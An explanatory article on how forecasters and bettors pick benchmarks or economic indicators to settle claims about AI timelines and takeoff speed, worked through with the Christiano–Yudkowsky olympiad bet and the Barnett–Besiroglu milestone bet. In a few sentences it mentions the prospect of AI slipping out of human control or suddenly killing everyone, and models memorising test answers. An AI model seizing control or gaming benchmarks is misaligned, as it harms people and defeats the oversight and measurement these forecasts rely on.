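# Choosing benchmarks or economic indicators for bets and forecasts about AI progress

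## What a bet or forecast about AI progress has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can. Researchers and forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, in some cases by decades, and about how much the world will have changed by then. Some publish probabilities, on their own pages or on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, and others offer bets. Either way, they have to name in advance an outcome that will show who was right. It could be a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. It could also be an economic indicator, a statistic such as output, employment, interest rates, the revenue of AI companies or the share of firms that use AI.

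The choice between benchmarks and economic indicators matters because AI may do very well on tests for years before it has a visible effect on economic growth. People disagree about how long that gap will last, so they will draw different conclusions from the same test score.

### Why people bet in public

Public bets on AI tend to start as arguments over a vague claim. In April 2022 a forum user wrote that there was a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years away from extremely dangerous capabilities. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was strongly overstated and, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. Nobody can check on a given date whether capabilities are "extremely dangerous", so they had to list seven events instead, each with resolution criteria (written rules for deciding whether it had happened).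 The forum user then retracted the original post and praised the offer as an example of specific, constructive disagreement.

The other reason to bet is that a bettor who is wrong has to pay, on terms he agreed to and in front of everyone who saw the offer. A commentator whose prediction fails can usually say that he meant something milder. The sums are often too small to matter much. One person who took the 2022 bet wrote that the aim was to convince others that the belief was serious, and that the money would hardly affect the next three years.

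Some readers complained that Barnett and Besiroglu had given no argument for their view. Barnett replied that a bet is only a bet, and that fewer people would make one if they had to write out a full case each time. That seems right, but it also means that observers learn from a bet only that somebody holds a view and roughly how strongly, not why. A forecaster can explain a published forecast at any length, but may have no opponent with money at stake to object to loose wording.

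### When AGI arrives, and how suddenly

A person's timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI, or some other stated level of AI, arrives. People usually quote only one or two points from it. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a little under 30% to the full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Automating that one field could happen before AGI as defined above, so readers comparing timelines have to check which milestone each one uses.

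Takeoff is the passage from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world. On the fast-takeoff view, AI has little economic effect until shortly before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. On the slow-takeoff view, it has very large and growing economic effects for years before then. The word "slow" is misleading, because a slow takeoff would still be very quick by ordinary standards and need not come late. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used "takeoff" for the passage from AGI to AI far beyond human ability, while much of the later debate concerns the years leading up to AGI.

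A view about the date and a view about the suddenness can go together in any of four ways:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI soon** | AI has little effect on the economy today. Within a few years it automates its own research, and its abilities run far ahead before most firms have reorganised around it. | AI is already starting to raise output. The effect grows each year and is very large by the time AGI arrives, a few years from now. |
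| **AGI late** | AI remains a useful but modest tool for decades. Then researchers find a missing idea, and the rest follows within months. | AI takes over one kind of work after another for decades, and AGI comes at the end of a long boom. |

Barnett put himself in the bottom right corner in 2022. He did not believe in a fast takeoff, and he saw a huge gap between good results on a handful of benchmarks and an economy that AI has reshaped. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI now belong in the top right because they expect AGI very soon but expect it to change the physical world very slowly. She cautions that the people with the very shortest timelines often have a milder version of "AGI" in mind, which makes the time from AGI to radical superintelligence look longer than it would under a strict definition.

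All four combinations are coherent, but they are not equally likely. Cotra notes that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later date. People have preferences about takeoff as well as predictions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for example, argues that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe.

### Two ways to measure takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined slow takeoff numerically in a 2018 post. Under his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. When AI Impacts, a research group, compared this definition with estimates of past world output, it stated the general rule that the economy must have completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less before any doubling in *n*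 years begins.

The condition separates slow takeoffs from fast ones only if the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would satisfy it, since output also doubles over a four-year period that includes that year, provided it did not shrink in the other three. Suppose that output doubles during 2036. If it grew by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in the four years before, it had already more than doubled by the end of 2035 (1.10 × 1.15 × 1.25 × 1.40 ≈ 2.2), and the takeoff was slow. If it grew by 3%, 3%, 5% and 20%, it had risen by only about a third, and the takeoff was fast, assuming no earlier four-year doubling.

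A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, output takes some 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an enormous boom. His definition also leaves little room in the top right corner of the table. Someone who in late 2026 expects a slow takeoff, with the first one-year doubling in 2031, has to believe that growth will average 19% a year from the start of 2027 at the latest. People can still hold the position in that corner if they think that AGI will not bring one-year doublings soon after it arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

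Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone now doing those tasks. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He estimates that 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of extra output, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour.

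His estimate of the length starts from a guess that training AGI takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) as training the 20% system. If only human effort and spending increased effective compute, it would grow about tenfold every two years, and closing the gap would take eight years. But AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the research, which shortens his best-guess case to about five years. When he varies the assumptions over their plausible ranges, the median is about three years, with a tenth of the cases under ten months and a tenth over a decade. The same calculation supports Cotra's remark about dates. If AGI is easy to build, the gap is probably small, so an early AGI tends to go with a fast takeoff.

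Davidson considered a measure closer to Christiano's, the time from 5% to 30% annual growth. He granted that it is easy to measure, but worried that AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks held output back. His own measure depends on the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. No statistical office publishes that share, and Davidson concedes that it would be hard to work out in practice, so two bettors would need a judge to settle a bet on it. They could settle Christiano's question from published figures, though perhaps not until the world economy was already doubling in a year.

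The two measures can also give different results for the same events. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow smoothly for years but be too small to noticeably affect total output until just before it dominates the economy, so the technology advances slowly while output jumps.

Christiano's definition can classify similar growth paths differently, even when neither has a sudden jump. If the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year and the AI part triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when the AI part is nearly as large as the rest. By then, output is about 2.2 times its level four years earlier, so the takeoff is slow. If the AI part instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when the AI part is only about half as large as the rest. Output has then risen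 by about two thirds in four years, so the takeoff is fast.

### From test scores to national output

People can measure several things between a test score and a growth figure. Tom Cunningham's *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) arranges the available data in what he calls a waterfall. Capabilities, which benchmarks measure, are at the top. Uplift, the help that AI gives to workers, is next, and researchers measure it as a change in productivity. The later steps are adoption (which occupations, industries and groups of people use AI), usage (what they use it for) and economic effects such as changes in hiring and wages. Revenue is not one of Cunningham's steps, but it fits after usage because it depends on what customers will pay for, and national output belongs at the end.

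Each link usually lags the one before, for somewhat different reasons. Benchmark tasks are clearly specified and come with the needed information and a way to check the answer. Most tasks at work do not, so a system that passes the test may still need new software around it, and people who have learned where to trust it, before it saves anyone time. AI companies will probably close this gap early. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents produce over three days' worth of research for each day its researchers work (Fortune, 2026). The figure is OpenAI's own and covers staff who know the systems better than almost anyone, so it is weak evidence of the gains in an insurance office.

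Adoption comes later because each firm has to find out that the tool helps, pay for it, get legal approval and rearrange jobs around it, and firms do this at different speeds. After a firm buys access, its staff may use AI for a few minor tasks at first and for central ones only later. Revenue excludes free users, and falling prices can hold it down while usage climbs. Output is the slowest to show a change, because AI has to affect a large share of the economy before the total moves visibly, the tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from the ones it can, and statisticians publish their figures after the fact. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo objects to output as a measure because of this lag, since humanity might lose control of events before growth picks up.

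The order is not strict, because firms sometimes buy AI before it makes anyone more productive, and investors can bid up prices on expectation alone. Forecasters can also expect a great deal at the top of the chain and little at the bottom. Cunningham found that the median Metaculus forecasts in October 2025 showed rapid progress in AI capabilities but fairly flat economic variables. He warned against reading too much into this, since a smooth median can hide sharp disagreement among forecasters.

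### Turning odds into probabilities

The terms of a bet reveal something about what each side believes. Suppose that a bettor stakes an amount *S* to win an amount *W*, and thinks that the chance of winning is *p*. The expected gain is *pW* − (1 − *p*)*S*, which is positive only if

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *W*).

At even odds, both sides stake the same amount, and a bettor needs a chance of winning above 50% to expect a profit. Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds on events by the start of 2026, and odds of three to one in their own favour for the start of 2030. One person who took the later date staked $1,500 to win $500. That bettor needed the events to be more than 75% likely (1,500 / 2,000) to expect a profit, while the other side needed only a chance above 25% that they would not happen. One commenter mixed up the two numbers, describing the offer as a bet against anything more than 25%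 likely by 2030, when the figure should have been 75%.

In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine learning engineer offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, after hearing Burja say on a podcast that it was perhaps 20 to 50 years away. To expect a profit, the engineer would have needed to put the probability above about 91%. The engineer may not have been that confident, because the post explains the long odds as a way to make a small bet interesting. Odds show what a bettor believes only when the bettor cares mainly about the money, and people who bet in public often also want attention for a view.

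The odds a bettor asks for on an event do not by themselves show when the bettor expects AGI. Several readers thought that Barnett and Besiroglu, by asking for such favourable odds, had effectively admitted that AGI had a substantial chance of arriving within four to eight years. Barnett disagreed because the events on the list fell well short of AGI. He expected a slow takeoff, so he could think the events fairly likely by 2030 and still expect AGI much later. A reader who expected a fast takeoff would see a much smaller gap between those events and AGI, and could reasonably infer a short timeline from the same odds.

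## Finding an outcome on which the two sides disagree

Two people who expect very different futures in the long run can still expect the same things over the next few years, which leaves them nothing to bet on in that period. The first step is for each to write down a probability for every outcome they can think of, and then to compare lists. Only outcomes to which they give clearly different probabilities are worth writing terms for. If both give an 80% chance that AI will pass some test by 2028, the result will not help anyone decide which of them to trust, however much they disagree about what comes afterwards.

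### How much a result is worth

The usual measure of the gap is the likelihood ratio: the probability that one side gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other side gave to it. By Bayes' rule, an observer who is weighing the two sides should multiply the odds by this ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that Ann gave an event a 60% chance, Ben gave it 20%, and it happens. The ratio of their probabilities is 3, so someone who trusted them equally before should now favour Ann three to one. Forecasters often take the base-2 logarithm of this ratio and count the evidence in bits. Each bit doubles the odds, and forecasters can add the bits from separate questions if the questions are independent.

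The table gives the credit for four pairs of forecasts. The last column is the average credit a side would earn if its own forecast were the true chance.

| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Credit to the higher side if it happens | Credit to the lower side if it does not | Average credit to the side that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 0.21 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 8% | 16% | 1 bit | 0.13 bits | 0.04 to 0.05 bits |
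| 1% | 16% | 4 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.19 to 0.44 bits |
| 33% | 67% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 bits |

The first two pairs are both eight percentage points apart, but the gap matters more near zero, where eight points can double a probability. In both the second and fourth pairs, the side with the higher probability gains one bit if the event happens. The fourth pair still makes a much better question, because one side will gain a full bit whatever happens, while in the second the gain will most likely be an eighth of a bit.

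### The olympiad prediction

The second row of the table comes from a debate about takeoff between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky in November 2021. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a fast takeoff. They ended up disagreeing about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each session, each worth seven points. The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year.

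*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records two forecasts of whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. They staked their reputations as forecasters rather than money.

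Treating the two limits as exact figures, the credit is

- if an AI wins gold: log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky;
- if none does: log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit, to Christiano.

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a probability higher than 16%. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI won, and thought it fair that Yudkowsky should then risk more if none did. Yudkowsky did not raise his number, and Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

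Christiano first wrote that an observer who gave them equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight if there was none. A commenter thought this was far too strong and suggested factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. He explained that the arithmetic was right for the two forecasts as stated, but that each came from a few hours' thought by someone who had not studied the question carefully. Observers want to know whose general model of AI is better, and a hasty forecast is only noisy evidence of that.

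The two men had also given probabilities for slightly different events. Yudkowsky's was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano's was for a system built before the contest. Shortly before the 2025 exam, in comments on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that he would have given about 10% if an AI could attempt that year's problems until December. Compared with Yudkowsky's 16%, that would have made a gold about two thirds of a bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor.

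### Why they settled on a mathematics contest

Neither man thought an olympiad was a good test of their dispute about takeoff, but they chose it after a long search had turned up little else. Yudkowsky proposed several events that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as programmers of fairly ordinary skill earning $10 million a year, or a developer spending $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano did not expect these either, so the two did not disagree where Yudkowsky had thought they would. Christiano thought humanity would have to face the danger of losing control of AI before anyone spent that much on a training run. They did disagree about economic growth, and Christiano offered a bet on it, but he admitted it was hard to find terms under which Yudkowsky could collect before the world ended.

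Yudkowsky's forecast makes it hard to find an outcome on which the two sides disagree. In the debate that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, he said that he mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Until then, his forecast for world output looks much like that of someone who thinks AI will never have much effect, and afterwards nobody would be alive to settle a bet. He also argued that after a fast takeoff, people will always be able to point to some earlier system that led up to it, as AlphaFold led up to AlphaFold 2. If so, the existence of weaker forerunners cannot count against him, and a bet would need to specify how much those forerunners had changed the world.

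The two also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction of his own. According to Christiano's post, they found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days". The third row of the table shows the kind of result they missed, in which a forecaster who gives 1% to something that happens loses four bits at once. Christiano was uneasy about the bet they did find because his probability was the more extreme one. He would have preferred a question on which he was near 50% and Yudkowsky was the contrarian.

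When two people go through dozens of questions looking for their widest disagreement, they will often land on one that somebody has not looked into. Christiano's first reaction was to rule out a gold by 2025. Within the week he had looked up past problems and medal thresholds and raised his number to 8%, although AI had not advanced in the meantime. In his comments on Manifold, he attributed the early error partly to people's tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he had competed at the olympiad in 2008) and partly to adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the claim he disagreed with most. A pair can correct for this bias by reading up on the question separately before they fix their numbers, and by betting only if a gap remains. Christiano did this more thoroughly than Yudkowsky, who spent less time revising.

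### What the medal depended on

Christiano was most confident that the hardest olympiad problems would be very difficult for machines, especially those that need an idea invented for that problem. A gold medal is a poor test of this because four complete solutions out of six are enough in some years. Problems 1 and 4 are often close to mechanical, and he thought existing methods could already solve most of the geometry. With four olympiads in the period, there was a fair chance that one would suit machines, and most of his 8% came from that possibility.

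A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought even this understated the problem, and pointed to the 2015 exam paper. Its five easiest problems were two in geometry, a simple one in combinatorics, an equation to be solved in whole numbers and an equation for an unknown function. A program built for these types of problems might have scored 35 points out of 42 without coming close to being able to solve the sixth.

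The forecast about the hardest problem was meant to avoid this, but it had the same weakness. Christiano's rule for picking the problem in advance was to use problem 6, but to switch to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Another commenter pointed out that problem 3 in 2005 was an inequality that the right software could prove in one line, and thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win gold. Christiano then estimated a 10% chance that an inequality of this type would be picked as the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That scenario alone has a 5% chance, more than the 4% he had given to the whole event. He conceded that his definition was flawed but did not change his forecast.

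Christiano's rule for switching problems mattered in 2024. That year Google's AlphaProof, a system specialised in formal proofs, and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, though some took days. They solved problem 6, but because it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, and they had failed to solve that one.

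In *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave the same warning as the commenters. The meaning of a gold would depend on whether the problems happened to suit AI and be hard for people, or suit people and be hard for AI. Epoch added that even a gold for AlphaProof might be uninformative, because it could come from brute force on problems that needed little creativity.

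### July 2025

Shortly before the exam, Manifold's traders, who bet with play money, put the chance of a gold medal at 45%. OpenAI announced on 19 July that an unreleased language model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Google announced its own result two days later. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems had solved problems 1 to 5 and received the same score.

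Under Manifold's rules, the market would resolve to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano had already said he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough problems for gold within the time limit. According to a later comment under his post, the market resolved to yes and he confirmed it. So Yudkowsky won his one bit. He would have lost under the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, the public contest that the two had started from, because those rules required developers to release the system openly before the first day of the olympiad. Yudkowsky had objected to that condition in 2021 as a practical obstacle unrelated to capability.

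Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did in any of the four years. He earned no credit for this over Yudkowsky, who had never given a probability of his own. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only log₂(96/92), or about 0.06 bits.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result revealed almost no new capability, although it impressed many people. The argument uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard, but in 2025 the five that the systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, which only two other problems have reached since 2000. AI had already solved problems rated above 25. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before, and in May 2025 Google had reported that a version of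 its Gemini model had solved one rated 30 from the American national olympiad. The gold therefore showed only that AI's ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", which observers already knew.

Epoch also read the proofs. Four of the five solved problems could be done with patient or obvious steps, and the models solved them much as people do. On problem 1, which is easy for anyone who can picture the lines in it, the models wrote paragraphs of algebra where Chen needed a sentence. Epoch did see progress in reliability, because the models could submit only one answer to each problem and still produced five complete proofs without a gap, in a form that can't be checked automatically.

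Epoch's argument about the medal itself is convincing, but it does not cancel Yudkowsky's bit. Epoch compared the result with what people knew in June 2025, while the bet was about what Yudkowsky and Christiano expected in 2021. Most of the surprising progress came between those dates. Christiano said before the exam that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

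### Credit for the forecaster, evidence for the theory

Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. On takeoff, he reasoned that a gold would suggest that AI advances more through determined pushes by engineers and less through the steady growth of machine learning systems.

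Raising his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% changes the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 1.2 bits of evidence. Combined with his overall 8% chance of a gold, this implies a chance of about 13% if takeoff would be fast and about 6% if it would be slow (0.3 × 13.3% + 0.7 × 5.7% ≈ 8%). Without a gold, his probability of a fast takeoff would have dropped only to about 28%. He also said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

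Christiano did not claim much precision for any of this, and he listed many things the bet did not test. It was a weak test of whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, because theorem proving had almost no trend. He expects smooth progress mainly in fields where many people work, and few had been working on theorem proving. The bet also could not show whether companies would invest heavily in economically important uses of AI before AGI, which is central to his case for a slow takeoff. He and Yudkowsky were even optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving. Their forecasts differed mostly because they had different intuitions about how hard olympiad problems are for machines.

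Other people reached Yudkowsky's side of the bet without his theory. One commenter took that side in 2022 but said their reasons were probably different from his. Another put the chance at 30%, based only on a hunch that the task would be easier than most people thought, and so beat Yudkowsky by log₂(30/16), or about 0.9 bits. That is nearly as much as Yudkowsky gained over Christiano, but it doesn't show that the commenter had a better theory of takeoff.

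The bet also made no distinction between a gold won by a specialised system and one won by a general language model. Christiano had thought that a gold would most likely come from a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, ad hoc combinatorics problems. Language models won gold in a year with a high threshold, and the problem they missed was hard combinatorics. TheBayesian, in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, thought that Google's specialised system from 2024 might well have won gold on that year's easy paper, and was surprised only that a general language model could do it.

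People who believe in smooth progress can also cite the IMO gold as evidence for their view. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued afterwards that the result fit a steady trend measured by METR, a group that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Commenters fairly objected that nobody had made this prediction in advance, and that a trend in software tasks may not carry over to olympiad problems, so the claim is only weak evidence for smooth progress. But if the trend does carry over, the man who expects sudden jumps won his bet on an event that a steady trend also predicted.

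## Using benchmark milestones

The olympiad bet depended on six new problems a year, so one unusual exam paper could decide it. A standard benchmark carries less of that risk because it usually has hundreds or thousands of fixed questions. Bettors can read many of these in advance and can often check how earlier systems scored. Developers normally publish a new model's scores when they release it, so bettors can settle without waiting for a statistical office to collect and revise its figures. They can also bet on the near future. In June 2026, Metaculus was collecting forecasts of the highest scores that AI would reach on several benchmarks before September.

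Test scores also depend very little on the business cycle. A recession would reduce employment, and probably AI revenue, even if AI kept improving. A model that could answer 85% of a set of questions would still be able to, although smaller training budgets might slow the progress of later models. Barnett also considered benchmarks fairly neutral between views of takeoff, which is why he and Besiroglu mostly relied on them in 2022.

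Thresholds for benchmark milestones are hard to choose because a percentage on an unfamiliar test is hard to interpret. Barnett and Besiroglu set one of the thresholds in their bet without looking through the questions, and they conceded the whole bet within two years.

### The bet of April 2022

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one of these seven events would happen by the deadline:

| Milestone | What would count |
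|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | An average above 80% in every subject |
| A very large training run | More than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for one model, or computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices |
| MATH, competition problems for school students | Above 90% without a calculator or any other program |
| APPS, programming problems | Above 80% of the competition-level problems, with one attempt at each and every test case passed |
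| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, with no need to release the system openly |
| A robot that does the dishes | Handles a full dishwasher load and puts the dishes away, with errors in under 1% of tests, in less than 120% of the time a person takes |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, according to figures from Tesla |

They excluded any benchmark result that involved cheating, such as training a model on the test questions. Two people accepted bets. Tomás B. took the even $500 bet for the start of 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 on the start of 2030.

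A list like this is riskier than it looks for the side betting against it. Suppose that each of the seven events had a 25% chance and that they were independent. The chance of one event at most is then

0.75⁷ + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.44,

so Barnett and Besiroglu would have been more likely to lose an even bet than to win it, although every single event was unlikely. At about 34% each, their chance of winning falls to 25%, the point at which the 2030 bet stops being profitable for them. The events were not really independent, because a general advance in AI would bring several of them closer at once. That helped Barnett and Besiroglu. If all seven had been certain to happen together or not at all, with a 25% chance, they would have won three times out of four.

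### Why someone with short timelines could refuse

The forum post that prompted the offer put the chance that its warning was right at just over 30%. Several readers pointed out that someone who believed this had no reason to accept odds that required more than 75% confidence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave the post's claim a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one, and that the 2026 version required only 50%. One critic agreed that the milestones were more likely than the danger, but thought going from 30% to over 70% was a big jump.

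The size of that jump is easy to work out. Suppose that a reader gives a 30% chance to dangerous AI by 2030, and is certain that at least two milestones would come first in that case. If *x* is the chance of two milestones in the other 70% of cases, the reader should accept the 2030 bet only if

0.3 + 0.7*x* > 0.75, which means *x* > 0.64.

The reader would have to think the milestones fairly likely even if the post's warning was wrong, and the post gave no reason to think so. The critics were therefore right about the 2030 odds. For the 2026 bet, the same calculation requires an *x* of only about 29%. Barnett's reply is stronger for that bet, but the post's window of three to seven years ran until 2029, so its supporters did not have to expect the danger by 2026.

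The critics also doubted that the milestones would come first. The original poster said that only MMLU and APPS, of the seven, had seemed likely in the future he envisioned, though he was less familiar with the two mathematics milestones. He said an AI might become extraordinarily good at software engineering while understanding the physical world little better than today's systems do, so it could be dangerous before it could drive or wash dishes. Barnett found this baffling, because AGI would then arrive with almost no warning.

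Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he thought his chance of winning was somewhat better than the 25% he needed.

### How the bet ended

In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics and science, which scored just over 50% on MATH. Barnett then put his chances of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the levels at which he would expect to break even. By November he thought he would probably lose.

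OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and commenters soon declared the bet over. The model averaged above 80% on MMLU, but Barnett pointed out that nobody had shown that it scored above 80% in every subject. Another commenter cited a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett answered that the terms referred to the cost of one training run, not the price of the machine. He conceded on 16 March, having written that he did not look forward to years of people claiming victory early. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

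Matthew and Tamay would have lost the 2026 bet anyway. By July 2025, language models had passed 90% on MATH and won gold at the olympiad. That February, traders in the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* had put their chance of winning at 8%. The MATH result was still open to dispute, since some researchers found that models did worse when the numbers in the problems changed, which could mean that the models had seen the originals in training. Commenters replied that problem-setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the altered problems may be harder.

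Losing the bet changed Barnett's timelines less than one might expect. When he revised them in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022), he did not list the bet's benchmarks among his reasons. He gave 2047 as his median for the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance occurs, and about 2035 as the most likely date. ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could learn to reason through many steps. He also thought companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training, and he cut his estimate of the delay from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10.

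One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the original post's claim, since the bet had failed to refute it. Barnett disagreed and said his answer depended on what people meant by AGI. If they meant AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. If they meant AI that radically transforms human life, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The likelihood ratio for the 2030 bet supports his disagreement. If a believer in short timelines had given a 90% chance that Barnett would lose, and Barnett had given 55%, his loss would provide only log₂(90/55), or about 0.7 bits, of evidence for the believer's view.

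### Barnett's second look at the milestones

Before conceding, Barnett went through the list again and decided he had reasoned badly about almost every item. He thought the bet had been a bad one even for someone with medium or long timelines.

MMLU scores were rising fast enough to pass 90% within a few years. One writer had believed that random guessing would get 20%, but it gets 25% because each question has four options. He concluded that a score of 80% would not even show high competence in a subject. A commenter disagreed, noting that experts score about 90% and ordinary people only about 35%.

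The computing used for the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and at that rate he would easily lose the bet's item on training runs by 2026. The leading companies rarely publish what a run costs, so judging whether any developer has since passed $1 billion, as the bet defines it, requires outside estimates.

Barnett had already misjudged the difficulty of the MATH benchmark. He downloaded the problems only after Google's announcement. Before that, he had relied on descriptions by other people, including the benchmark's creators, and on the hard examples that people had picked for blog posts. He found that many of the problems required only putting numbers into a standard method, and later estimated their share at about 80%. The previous best score, 6.9%, came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and nobody had fine-tuned anything larger on the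 problems. Barnett mainly concluded that MATH was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. A commenter replied that he should still shorten his timelines, because existing models had evidently been able to do more than he had thought when he made the bet. That seems right, since the weak baseline had misled him about the models as well as the test.

APPS checks a program by running it on test cases, but the paper on DeepMind's AlphaCode had shown that incorrect programs could pass every test. Barnett thought Christiano might have exaggerated how hard it is to win gold at the olympiad.

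He was also puzzled by his own threshold for Tesla. Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, and he had meant to require roughly human-level driving but hadn't worked out the numbers. This self-criticism may have been too harsh, because his definition of a major mistake included gross traffic violations and anything that would stop the car from reaching its destination. One commenter doubted that most people could drive 100,000 miles without a risky blunder. Three years after the offer, Tesla still hadn't met the milestone.

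Commenters also criticized the dishwashing robot milestone, the only item that Barnett still defended. He had required a published failure rate and natural starting conditions, so a video of a robot repeating programmed movements would not count. A commenter who worked with robots considered the speed requirement especially harsh. Another said that engineers might become able to build such a robot but never bother to, leaving the milestone unmet for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

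### Checks before choosing a threshold

Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken the bet, and guessed that they, like him, had not looked closely at the benchmarks. Four checks would have exposed most of the problems he found: reading the questions, calculating the score expected from guessing, checking where the baseline came from, and extrapolating the trend.

Reading the questions can show that a threshold is too high as well as too low. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, very unevenly spread across subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and in about 30% the official answer was wrong. A system that knew the right answer to every question would therefore score at most about 70% in virology. The best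 models at the time scored 60% on the full set and around 90% on the questions without errors. Top scores were also below 80% in college chemistry (65%) and professional law (75%).

GPT-4 averaged above 80% on MMLU within a year, but scoring above 80% *in every subject* may be impossible without cheating. To pass in virology, a model would probably have to memorise wrong answers from the test, and the bet's terms excluded models trained on test questions. Gema and colleagues found signs of memorisation in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones.

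The score from guessing matters less for a high threshold than Barnett thought. If a system knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from *n* options, then

expected score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

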